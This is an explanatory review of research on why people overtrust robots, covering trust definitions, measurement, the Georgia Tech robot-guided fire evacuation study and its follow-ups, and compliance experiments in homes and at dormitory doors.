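# Expressive robot faces and bodies, and why people trust robots too much

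## What does it mean to trust a robot too much?

Researchers call it overtrust when someone accepts a risk because they underestimate how likely a machine is to fail or how much harm its failure would do. Overtrust in robots is a topic in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people behave around robots. Overtrust matters more now that robots have moved out of fenced-off factory cells and into hospitals, streets and homes, where they meet people who have had no training with them.

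Many of these robots have a face, eyes that turn towards whoever is speaking, or a warm voice. An expressive display is any facial expression, gaze, gesture, posture or tone of voice that people read as showing an inner state. Engineers can give a robot a concerned face without making it any better at its job, so such displays may lead people to trust robots more than they should. But people have also followed a faceless robot during what looked like a real fire, even though it had already made mistakes, so a face can't be the only cause of excessive trust. Working out how much it contributes requires clear definitions, starting with "trust".

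### Trust and calibration

Most researchers start from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to depend on automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. The agent can be a person or a machine. By this definition, people don't need to trust a robot if they can predict its every move or if its failure couldn't harm them.

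Calling trust an attitude separates it from behaviour. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may be too busy to switch off a system they don't much trust. Another popular definition, from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, note that studies that start from different definitions are hard to compare. In what follows, trust means the attitude.

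Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine beyond its abilities misuse it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads people to leave useful machines idle, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. People can also trust a machine for the wrong function. A hospital robot might navigate corridors very well but be unable to tell which patient needs help, and a visitor who has watched it steer well all week has learned nothing about the quality of its medical advice. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that is matched to each of a machine's functions separately.

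Trusting people aren't necessarily gullible. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as an idea worth investigating, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

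Some sociologists would object to calling this trust at all. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) point out that trust between people creates obligations on both sides and leaves the trusting person open to betrayal. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, they argue that a robot can disappoint someone but can't betray them, because betrayal takes self-interest and an intention to harm. People might then merely rely on robots, as they do on tools. The distinction is fair, but it changes little about the danger, since someone who follows a robot the wrong way in a burning building is equally badly off whether we call it trust or reliance. Wacquez and colleagues also accept that people often hold robots to social expectations anyway, and can react to a breach much as they would if a person had let them down.

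### Overtrust and its neighbours

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues (2021) quote a fuller definition from earlier robotics research that is more useful here. A person overtrusts a robot when they misjudge the risk of an action because they underestimate the chance that the robot will fail, the loss if it does, or both. For example, someone who knows how often a robot drops things can still overtrust it with a kettle of boiling water if they underestimate the harm a spill would do.

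Overtrust overlaps with automation bias and complacency, and researchers often mention the three together. Aroyo and colleagues describe automation bias as thinking a technology is more capable than it is, while other researchers use the term for the habit of deferring to a machine when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency is a lapse of attention. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

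Suppose a night guard works with a patrol robot. If the guard stops checking its camera feed because the phones keep ringing, that is complacency. If the guard can see an open door on another monitor but still believes the robot's report that everything is locked, that is automation bias. If the guard sends the robot alone to look for a gas leak, wrongly sure that it would never miss one, that is overtrust. According to Aroyo and colleagues, overtrust differs from complacency in that the person actively assumes the robot has an ability it lacks.

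### When following the robot is a mistake

Suppose a robot offers to guide a visitor out of an unfamiliar building. It picks the wrong way 30% of the time, but the visitor thinks it does so 5% of the time. A wrong turn does 100 units of harm (such as lost time or injury), finding the way out alone does 10, and following the robot does none when it is right.

The expected loss from following the robot is the chance of a wrong turn multiplied by the loss it causes. The visitor estimates this as 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than the 10 units lost by going alone, so the visitor follows. The real expected loss is 0.30 × 100 = 30. The visitor should have gone alone, because following loses 20 more units on average. More generally, following makes sense when *p* × *L* is less than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the robot is wrong, *L* is the loss when it is, and *C* is the loss from the best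 alternative. Here the break-even point is a failure rate of 10%.

If the building fills with smoke, the loss from finding one's own way rises to 40. The robot is as bad as before and the visitor's opinion of it is just as high, so the visitor still overtrusts it. This time the overtrust does no harm, because following the robot carries a loss of only 30 and is now the right choice. An observer who sees only a person walking behind a robot can't tell the two cases apart.

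People can also trust a robot too much by underestimating the loss if it fails. A visitor who knows that the robot fails 30% of the time, but thinks the loss from a wrong turn is 20 instead of 100, will estimate the expected loss from following it at 6 and follow it.

Some people follow the robot without overtrusting it. Suppose another visitor estimates every number correctly but would feel rude turning the robot down in front of other people, and counts that feeling as a loss of 25 units. Going alone now means a total loss of 35 units and following means a loss of 30, so they follow. Whether embarrassment is a good reason to risk a wrong turn is a separate question. A friendly face could plausibly lead people to follow by making refusal more awkward, without changing their opinion of the robot's navigation.

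In experiments where the robot fails first and then asks people to follow it, it can still be reasonable for them to follow, given what they believed beforehand. Suppose a visitor arrives as confident in robots as if they had already followed one on twenty trips and it had made one wrong turn, which is where the 5% comes from. The robot now gets lost in front of them. That makes two wrong turns in 21 trips, or about 9.5%, which is still just under the break-even point, so the visitor follows again. The visitor's mistake was their initial confidence in robots, not how they updated it after the failure.

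### Compliance

Compliance means doing what a robot asks or advises when one could refuse. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (Boos, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) divides it into steps. The person has to perceive the robot's signal, understand it, and then choose to act on it. Someone who happens to walk the way a robot is pointing, without having noticed the robot, has not complied.

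The framework also needs a baseline. Boos and colleagues take over a formula from research on warning systems, in which people comply if they are more likely to take a necessary action with the signal than without it:

P(action | necessary, signal) > P(action | necessary, no signal)

If the signal makes the action less likely, the result is reactance, in which people resist what they feel is a threat to their freedom to choose. When a signal has no effect, Boos and colleagues suggest expecting half of people to act in line with it by chance. That seems too simple for many real settings. In a building with one familiar door, most people would probably head for that door even without a robot, so measuring the baseline is safer than assuming it.

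Boos and colleagues illustrate the framework with a robot and a person who meet at a narrow passage, where the robot signals that it wants to go first. Using earlier data on who people thought should have priority, they estimate compliance at 24% when the two have equally urgent errands and at 73% when the robot's errand is slightly more urgent. The signal is the same in both cases, so treating compliance as a measure of trust would mistake the effect of urgency for a threefold increase in trust.

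Compliance can also be harmless or even good. Aroyo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Gaudiello and colleagues in which people changed their answers to agree with a robot's suggestions. If the robot has better information than the person, as a robot tutor might, the person is just learning from it. Aroyo and colleagues call this a borderline case of overtrust, because a habit of agreeing when nothing is at stake might carry over to higher-stakes situations.

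### Ability and goodwill

People trust one another for different reasons. Lee and See adopt a common division of these into ability (can this person do it?), integrity (do they stick to acceptable principles?) and benevolence (do they want what is good for me?). For machines, they translate these into how well the machine performs, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Questionnaires reflect the same division. For instance, the robot-handover study *Intent-Handover* (2025) used one that scores a robot's competence and reliability separately from its benevolence.

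Expressive displays roughly follow this distinction. A display of competence, such as a confident tone or a brisk, purposeful gesture, suggests that the robot knows what it is doing. A display of care, such as a worried look or a soothing voice, suggests concern for the person. The display of care is odder on a machine because, if Baier's point about betrayal is right, the robot has no goodwill to express, only the intentions of the people who made it. Whether that makes the face deceptive is a question for ethics and law. Even sincere goodwill would not make the robot fail less often.

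A caring face might make people think a robot navigates well because, as Lee and See suggest, people reason from one ground for trust to another. They infer how a machine works from what it is for, and estimate how well it will perform from how it works. A robot that looks as if it wants to keep people safe may therefore seem designed to do so, and so able to. Lee and See also report that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. If that is also true of robots, a display of care might do its harm after the robot's first error, by keeping trust high when it should fall.

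Anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to a machine or designing it so that people do, could also reduce overtrust. Aroyo and colleagues observe that some people trust machines too much because they believe machines are objective and don't make mistakes. They add that a more human-like robot might weaken this belief, because everyone knows that humans err. For that reason, they consider blanket advice to avoid human-like design too simple. Only experiments can settle which effect is larger, and those experiments need a way to measure trust.

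### Measuring trust

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, observed choices and bodily signals. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found thirty such measures in use, none of which captures all of trust.

Questionnaires are cheap and address the attitude directly, but Kohn and colleagues found that researchers used home-made scales more often than any other measure, which makes results hard to compare across studies. Even the most popular established scale, a twelve-item checklist by Jian and colleagues, tends to produce overly positive answers. The systematic review *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found a similar pattern for robots, with 26.5% of studies relying on custom questions and 20.6% on validated tools.

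Two good questionnaires may also measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a study that used two established scales. One has items about performance, like "What percent of the time was the robot reliable", and the other has items about feelings, like "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A pleasant face could easily raise scores on the second kind of item without affecting the first. The percentage question is more useful for studying overtrust because researchers can compare the answer with the robot's actual record. People fill in both scales afterwards, though, so their answers rely on memory.

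Researchers can avoid that problem by recording whether people follow a robot's advice, hand it a task, double-check its work or take over from it. In the trust game, borrowed from economics, a participant decides how much money to send to a partner, knowing that the sum may triple on the way and that the partner may keep all of it. Such choices have real consequences, but trust is only one of their many possible causes. Kohn and colleagues warn that people may go along with a machine because they are overloaded, and that they rely more on themselves when the risk is high. Stites and colleagues add that two people can make the same choice with opposite opinions of the machine.

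How much people say they trust a machine can differ greatly from how much they rely on it. Some studies find a close match between the two, but others don't. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites a study by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Participants' reported trust differed so much from their actual use of the chatbot that Schmitt and colleagues coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

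Bodily signals are appealing measures of trust because researchers can record them continuously, without stopping anyone to fill in a form. The case for eye tracking is strongest, since people tend to keep watching a machine they don't trust. Heart rate and sweating are much harder to interpret because they rise with stress and effort. In a fire drill, they would rise whatever a person thought of the robot. Kohn and colleagues advise against using either as a main measure until there is better evidence for it.

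Brain recordings have given mixed results so far. An early experiment found that one brain response to an algorithm's errors was stronger when the algorithm was more reliable, as if the mistakes were more surprising. Stites and colleagues later had people watch a simulated algorithm that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. The same brain response appeared, but it was no stronger for the more reliable algorithm. Instead, a different response that came later was stronger for that algorithm.

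Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing observed choices with a validated questionnaire. To show overtrust, a study must also establish four things that a compliance rate doesn't measure: how likely people thought the robot was to fail, what they stood to lose, how often the robot actually failed, and what else they could have done.

### The person behind the robot

Many of these experiments are Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The method is popular because it lets researchers study how people would respond to abilities that no robot has yet. Researchers can also make the robot commit the same error at the same moment for every participant, which rarely happens with real malfunctions.

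In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls the robot, so the experimenters decide how reliable it is. Such a study can show how people treat a robot that behaves in a certain way. It can't show that any robot would behave that way by itself, or how often a real product would fail, so it provides little evidence about whether people trust real products the right amount. Aroyo and colleagues raise a subtler problem, which is that some of the hidden operator's perceptiveness may come through in what the robot does, so that participants credit the machine with more insight than it has. Guidelines for such studies therefore call for details about the operator, including their training, their error rate and whether they knew the hypothesis. Some of what looks like overtrust in the laboratory may be participants correctly sensing human intelligence behind the robot's timing. Running the experiment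 again with a robot that works alone would show how much.

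## Why did people follow a failing robot during a fire alarm?

The best-known evidence of overtrust in robots comes from a Wizard of Oz study at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Paul Robinette, then a doctoral student, and his colleagues hoped to station robots in high-rise buildings to lead people out in a fire. People often stay where they are when an alarm sounds, and those who leave tend to use the door they came in by, even if an emergency exit is closer. The researchers initially wanted to know whether anyone would trust a robot enough to follow it instead, but they ended up asking how to stop people from trusting it too much.

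### The Georgia Tech experiment

For Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed the robot through an office building to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. The robot went straight there for some volunteers, but for others it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

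In the conference room, the volunteer closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, brightly lit and pointing towards the back of the building. Robinette explained in a WUSF radio interview, *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), that volunteers had never seen the back exit before and that it had no exit sign. The front door, where they had come in, had one.

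*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 people in the main study followed the robot, including 13 who had watched it get lost minutes earlier. Because 13 is a small group, the true share of people who would refuse to follow a robot that had just got lost could be anywhere from zero to roughly 20%. If one person in five would refuse, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

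The robot was a red base on four wheels, with a lighted sign that read "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms holding LED-lit wands. It had no face, and its arms showed people where to go but expressed no feeling. Wagner reports in the lecture slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the team arrived at this design through tests with 368 people. A robot's movement alone wasn't enough to get directions across, but people easily understood a robot with several arms.

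The robot had no worried look or soothing voice, so a display of care can't explain why people followed it. Its sign, however, was a display of competence, because it suggested that someone had built the robot for exactly this situation. The experiment shows that people will follow a robot without a face, but it doesn't show whether they would have followed this one without the sign.

The experiment also had no control group. Every volunteer met the robot, so nobody knows how many would have gone out the back without it. Probably few would have, because people strongly prefer familiar doors. But the researchers had put smoke in the hallway the volunteers came in by, and someone who opens a door onto smoke might prefer another way out regardless of what a robot does.

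### The other 16 volunteers

After everyone in the main study had followed the robot, the team tested worse failures on small groups. Wagner's slides list five people who met an immobilised robot and six who received incorrect guidance, which leaves five for a condition with a "broken" robot. In that condition, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. During the emergency, the robot in the incorrect-guidance condition pointed into a dark room blocked by furniture.

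Robinette told WUSF that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two stood beside it without heading for either exit, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. Since all 26 people in the main study followed the robot, the five who didn't must have come from the small groups, where 11 of 16 (69%) followed. So fewer people obeyed the robot when its failures got bad enough. According to Georgia Tech, volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

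Two of the researchers later wrote that 95% of participants followed the robot or stood by it. Robinette's numbers give 39 of 42, or 93%, which is one person short of 95%. More importantly, both figures combine two kinds of behaviour. A person who stands next to a robot in a smoky hallway isn't following it, and may simply be confused. The share who followed the robot was 88%.

It's unclear how much of this was overtrust. The robot that drove in circles still got people to the right room, and the back exit it later pointed to was a real exit. Volunteers who heard that the robot had broken down might have assumed that someone had since repaired it, because it was now lit up and pointing. The dark room is the clearest case of overtrust, since people could see that the advice was bad. Most people in that condition still didn't take the safe way out, through the door they had come in by, and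 some headed for the dark room as directed. This is worrying, though the condition included only six people.

### On a screen, errors cost the robot followers

The result surprised Robinette because people had behaved very differently in simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two online experiments, with 106 and 129 recruits, in which people had to escape a virtual maze. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. One bad robot took 90 seconds, and another went straight to a corner with no exit and stopped there.

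Self-reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance. People's choices closely matched what they said about their trust, with a correlation of 0.745 between the two yes-or-no answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), which tested apologies in a simulated office evacuation, also reports that a single mistake can cause a large loss of trust.

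The maze team's pilot tests showed that people don't always notice when a robot has failed. One pilot robot searched the whole maze except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another got close to the exit and then kept driving into a wall, and participants didn't understand that it was stuck. If some of the Georgia Tech volunteers took the robot's wrong turn for a detour, they had less reason to distrust it than the researchers supposed.

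In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2019) ran a larger simulation that was closer to the Georgia Tech set-up. They recruited 480 people online and divided them into eight groups of 60. Each participant followed a silent robot with two arms through a virtual office to a meeting room. In half of the groups, the robot drove a figure eight around an office on the way. Then an emergency message appeared with a 40-second countdown.

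In some groups, one robot escorted the participant, stopping or coming closer if they didn't follow. In others, robots stood at the corridor junctions and each pointed to the next. Half the groups also saw a simulated crowd running the opposite way. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away. The table shows what share of each group followed the robot.

| | No earlier error | Earlier error |
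|---|---|---|
| Escorting robot, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Escorting robot, crowd going the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Pointing robots, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Pointing robots, crowd going the other way | 2% | 3% |

An error alone reduced the share of people who followed the escorting robot by 15 percentage points. With groups of 60, that gap could still be chance (by a standard test, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if errors made no difference). When a crowd was running the other way, the error reduced the share by 33 points, which is far too large a gap to attribute to chance. People seem to hold a mistake against a robot mainly when someone else is showing them another way out, and the Georgia Tech volunteers had no crowd to follow.

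Even so, the absence of a crowd can't explain the whole difference. Online, 60% of people followed the robot when it was escorting them, had made an earlier error and there was no crowd. If each of the 13 volunteers who had seen the robot get lost had been equally likely to follow it, the chance of all 13 doing so would have been 0.6¹³, or about 1 in 770. Something about being in the building made people much more willing to follow.

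### Robots that give reasons

The robots in that simulation never spoke. In a follow-up, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) had the robot show people a message. They used the hardest version of the task for an escorting robot, with an earlier error and a crowd running the other way. They recruited 240 new people, who each saw one of four messages, and used the 12% from the earlier study as the baseline.

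When the robot just asked people to follow it, 22% did. Adding "because I am a robot" brought the figure to 25%, and "because I am an emergency robot" to 32%. With "because I know the closest exit", it reached 44%, about the same as for a robot that had made no mistake. Only the last two messages were clearly more effective than saying nothing. Because the baseline group had taken part in an earlier study, some of the difference could also come from who signed up.

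The two exits were equally far away, so the robot's sentence suggesting that it knew of a closer one was false. The robot had also just led people in a figure eight, which 64% of participants in pilot tests rated as bad guidance. That sentence still led almost as many people to follow the robot as if it had not made the error. It made the robot seem competent without the use of a face, but did not make it any better at finding exits.

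Nayyar and colleagues expected more people to follow a robot that gave a reason, even an empty one like "Because I am a robot." They took the idea from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people complied more often with a request that came with a reason, even when the reason told them nothing new. Twice as many people followed the robot that gave the empty reason as followed the silent robot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the idea remains unproven. A longer explanation did no better than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

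### When the robot works

Wagner's group later returned to a real building. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. The robots offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed. (That figure matches 101 of 106 people, so it probably leaves a few out.)

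In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar and Wagner (2023) tested both an escorting robot and a chain of three pointing robots. A robot led each person to a cubicle to read an article. When the alarm sounded, the person could either follow the robot or leave the way they had come in. The paper's description of the procedure mentions no robot errors before the alarm.

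In the online simulations, only 27% of people followed pointing robots that had made no mistake, even with no crowd around. In the building, 95% of people followed the robot, counting both kinds together, so most of those who met a pointing robot probably followed it, unless very few people met one. People in the building were therefore more willing to follow robots in general, and forgiveness of the robot's mistakes may explain less of the Georgia Tech result than it first seemed to.

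Following a working robot isn't overtrust just because nearly everyone does it. Here, the robot's exit was farther away than the familiar one, so people who followed had to assume there was a reason for the detour, such as a blocked door. In a real fire, that assumption could be sensible or fatal, depending on what information the robot had. Wagner's 2021 review of evacuation research treats the share of people who follow a robot as a measure of their trust in it, but that share alone can't show that the trust was excessive.

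A better sign of overtrust would be that people follow bad robots as readily as good ones. At Georgia Tech, 13 out of 13 people followed the robot after good guidance, and 13 out of 13 followed it after bad guidance. But because everyone followed, the experiment could not show whether bad guidance reduced trust. Seeing the robot get lost may have lowered people's trust from very high to fairly high, which would still be enough to make them follow.

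There's also little independent evidence. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner reported knowing of only one evacuation experiment by another group that used a physical robot and human participants. In that experiment, by Boukas and colleagues, only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. The set-up was different, so this doesn't refute the Georgia Tech result, but it suggests that near-total obedience depends on how the experiment is set up.

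### Why they followed

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Authority can also matter when humans give the instructions. In *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment* (Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), 131 people chose exits during a simulated fire in an underground station. Fire wardens' instructions influenced their choices, and how much they did so could depend on how much authority people thought the wardens had.

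The evidence for robots is weaker. Nayyar and colleagues wrote "because I am an emergency robot" to remind people of the robot's authority, but it persuaded only four more people out of 60 than "because I am a robot" did. The sign on the Georgia Tech robot may have had a stronger effect, since people saw it from the start. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving the same robot a different sign, such as one for a floor cleaner, and seeing whether people still followed it.

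Time pressure alone doesn't explain much. The people in the online maze were also in a hurry, either to earn a bonus or to get out before a survival deadline. In the survival version, 50% of people still reported less trust after poor guidance, according to an earlier technical report by Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*.

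Fear may not explain why the Georgia Tech volunteers followed the robot, because they don't seem to have been very frightened. Wagner reports in his slides that they rated the emergency low for realism, although their answers did show a noticeable change in confusion. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) argue in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that people have a fight-or-flight response only when they believe they may be in danger, and that this response strongly affects their decisions.

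The slides also report that few volunteers noticed the exit sign and that they focused on the robot. This suggests a simpler explanation. A confused person opens a door, sees a brightly lit machine waving them in one direction, and goes. They don't compare the robot with the marked exit because they haven't noticed the exit. In that case, people followed the robot mainly because its lights and arms drew their attention, and a plain illuminated arrow might have worked nearly as well.

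The volunteers gave a different reason. The researchers later reported that most said they had felt the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. This explanation fits the definition of overtrust best, because it means that people underestimated how likely the robot was to fail. The belief isn't foolish, since a guide robot would normally have a map of the building and its exits, and a first-time visitor wouldn't.

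The reasons people give afterwards are hard to rely on, though, since someone who followed without thinking will still come up with one when asked. People also don't always have to believe in the robot's knowledge to follow it. In the first explanation experiment, 47% of participants said they had chosen the robot's guidance after the emergency began, but only 38% said they had believed it would find an exit quickly, so at least 9% chose the robot without expecting it to be quick.

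The most serious objection is that the volunteers may have assumed they were safe because they knew they were in a university experiment. If so, following even a very unreliable robot would have seemed harmless, and they may have thought the experimenter wanted them to do it. The low realism scores fit this explanation, as does the fact that the three people who went to the front door asked the experimenter what was going on.

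Assumed safety can't fully explain why people followed the robot, because people at home in front of a computer were even safer and were much less likely to follow it. The people at home also had less reason to be polite. Nobody was waiting for them at the front door, and they hadn't just spent several minutes walking behind the robot at a researcher's request. The volunteers in the building may have felt that ignoring the robot would break the rules of the experiment. If so, they were complying with the researchers as much as with the robot.

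Wagner accepts much of this. In his review, he argues that researchers can't assume people will behave in a real emergency as they do in the laboratory, and he and his colleagues concede that a sham emergency is hard to make convincing when people know they are in a study. Researchers can't put volunteers in real danger, so the objection will never go away completely. But they can make it very clear to volunteers that they are free to leave the robot, and see who stays.

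### Virtual reality and humanlike robots

That kind of experiment is easier to run in virtual reality, but the results are useful only if people behave there as they would in a real building. One preregistered study, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, tested this by repeating a real-world evacuation experiment in virtual reality. In both versions, people followed a robot, read an article and heard a fire alarm. The robot then tried to lead them away from nearby, familiar exits to a distant one. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot in virtual reality all closely matched the real-world results.

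The low rates of following online therefore can't be due just to the robot being virtual. Playing on a computer at home is very different from standing inside a simulated building with a headset on. People may also judge virtual and physical robots differently. In interviews for *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who had worked with a virtual robot based their trust on its results rather than its presence. That would help explain why mistakes reduce trust so much on a screen. But people who had worked with the physical robot played down its autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a robot in the room seems more knowledgeable. The task was also teamwork rather than an evacuation.

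*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment, designed by Holbrook and Wagner's team, that addresses several weaknesses of the Georgia Tech study. Participants meet a physical robot, then put on a headset and tour virtual university buildings with a copy of it. In the first building, the robot encourages them to explore wherever they like while it follows them, then asks them to lead the way out by any exit they choose. This should remove any impression that the rules require them to follow the robot.

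In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. The robot tells people to hide instead of leaving by nearby exits. Later it tries to lead them away from exits they have seen others escape through, to a distant exit close to the gunman. Following the robot is clearly a bad idea here, so anyone who does is much more likely to be overtrusting it. The experiment also has a proper baseline, in which the robot announces that it is powering down and gives no advice.

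Most importantly, the team varies how human the robot looks. Some people get RoboThespian, a humanoid robot, and others get a less humanlike machine, identified in the 2022 project description as Emergie, a pair of arms on a small wheeled base. The 2023 paper describes the method but doesn't report how many people followed the robot.

It does say that people are particularly likely to follow robots that look human. However, neither of the two evacuation studies it cites in that sentence, the Georgia Tech experiment and the study of explanations, compared a humanlike robot with another kind. A year earlier, Wagner and colleagues had written that the effect of the robot's human likeness on evacuees was still speculative.

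According to a more recent profile of Holbrook by his university, UC Merced, people in his virtual emergencies were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots, and in one study more than half of the participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay. This is the most direct evidence so far that a robot's appearance affects whether people follow it in an emergency, although a university profile is a much weaker source than published results.

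Even a large effect wouldn't show that the face was responsible. A humanoid's whole body differs from a pair of arms on wheels, and people may expect more of a machine that looks more expensive or advanced. To find out what the face contributes, researchers would have to change only the face and keep the body, voice and bad advice the same.

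## Who obeys a faulty or unknown robot outside an emergency?

Outside an emergency, people have time to think and can refuse a robot without risking their lives. If the Georgia Tech volunteers followed a failing robot mainly out of haste and fear, people should be much less cooperative in a kitchen or at a dormitory door. Sometimes they are, but in several experiments most people did what a robot asked, even when the request was strange or the robot had just made mistakes.

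### Odd requests in a friend's house

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, studied 40 people in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each person came alone, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, but the friend was late and only the friend's robot was there. The robot worked smoothly for some visitors, while for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. Both versions asked visitors to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. The robot then gave them the password to the friend's account.

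Visitors who met the faulty robot rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but were about as willing to do what it asked. Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) report in *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* that more than half of the participants followed requests such as the one about the orange juice. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect, though. If 20 people met each version of the robot, and its faults cut compliance from 80% to 50%, a standard test would fail to detect the drop about half the time.

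Visitors may also have thought that the faults had nothing to do with the requests. A robot that steers badly could still be right about what its owner wants done with old letters, and Lee and See recommend deciding whether to trust a machine function by function. This explanation fits the orange juice request less well, because it's hard to see why anyone would have thought the plant needed juice.

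People did think about consequences. Salem and colleagues found that their willingness to comply depended significantly on whether they could undo the result. Refusing would have been only a little awkward, but complying did them no harm either, because the letters and the plant belonged to a fictional friend.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) sorted the visitors' explanations into categories in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*. Of the 40 visitors, 26 (65%) said, in effect, that they were just following instructions, and eight (20%) mentioned that they were in an experiment. More may have complied because it was an experiment, since the researchers didn't ask about this directly. Some visitors brought up Stanley Milgram's study of obedience to authority, and some regarded the robot as an extension of the researchers.

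One visitor expressed something close to overtrust, expecting a robot to "always give me the right answer". But most of the explanations describe people who hadn't thought about the risk at all, rather than people who had misjudged it. The experiment is better evidence that people will comply with a robot after their opinion of it has dropped than that they overtrust it. It provides no evidence about faces, because the researchers varied the robot's performance and not its expression.

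In another experiment, Sarkar and colleagues had people build a toy racing car with Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that displayed face-like expressions and friendly text on a screen. Depending on the version, Baxter missed a part, gave wrong instructions for the first few steps, did both, or made no mistakes. The faults had no significant effect on how trustworthy or even how competent people thought it was. Baxter's face may have made people more forgiving, but the experiment can't test this because everyone saw the face. People may instead have forgiven the faults because they were only building a toy.

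### Letting a robot into a locked building

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, studied people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Over several evenings, a hidden operator controlled a TurtleBot, a plain wheeled robot with no face, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. When someone approached, the robot said in a synthetic voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors told residents not to let anyone follow them inside, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

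In some trials, the robot was inside and asked to be let out. In others, it carried a box of cookies in a case with the logo of Robot Grub, a delivery company the researchers had invented, and also said it was making a delivery. The table shows how many people or groups helped it.

| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
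| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Most people who were alone didn't let the plain robot in, so people don't obey every robot that speaks to them. But their refusal may have had little to do with distrust. Six out of ten wouldn't let it out either, even though that posed much less danger to the building. Many said they had no idea what the robot was for, and some saw no harm in leaving it alone.

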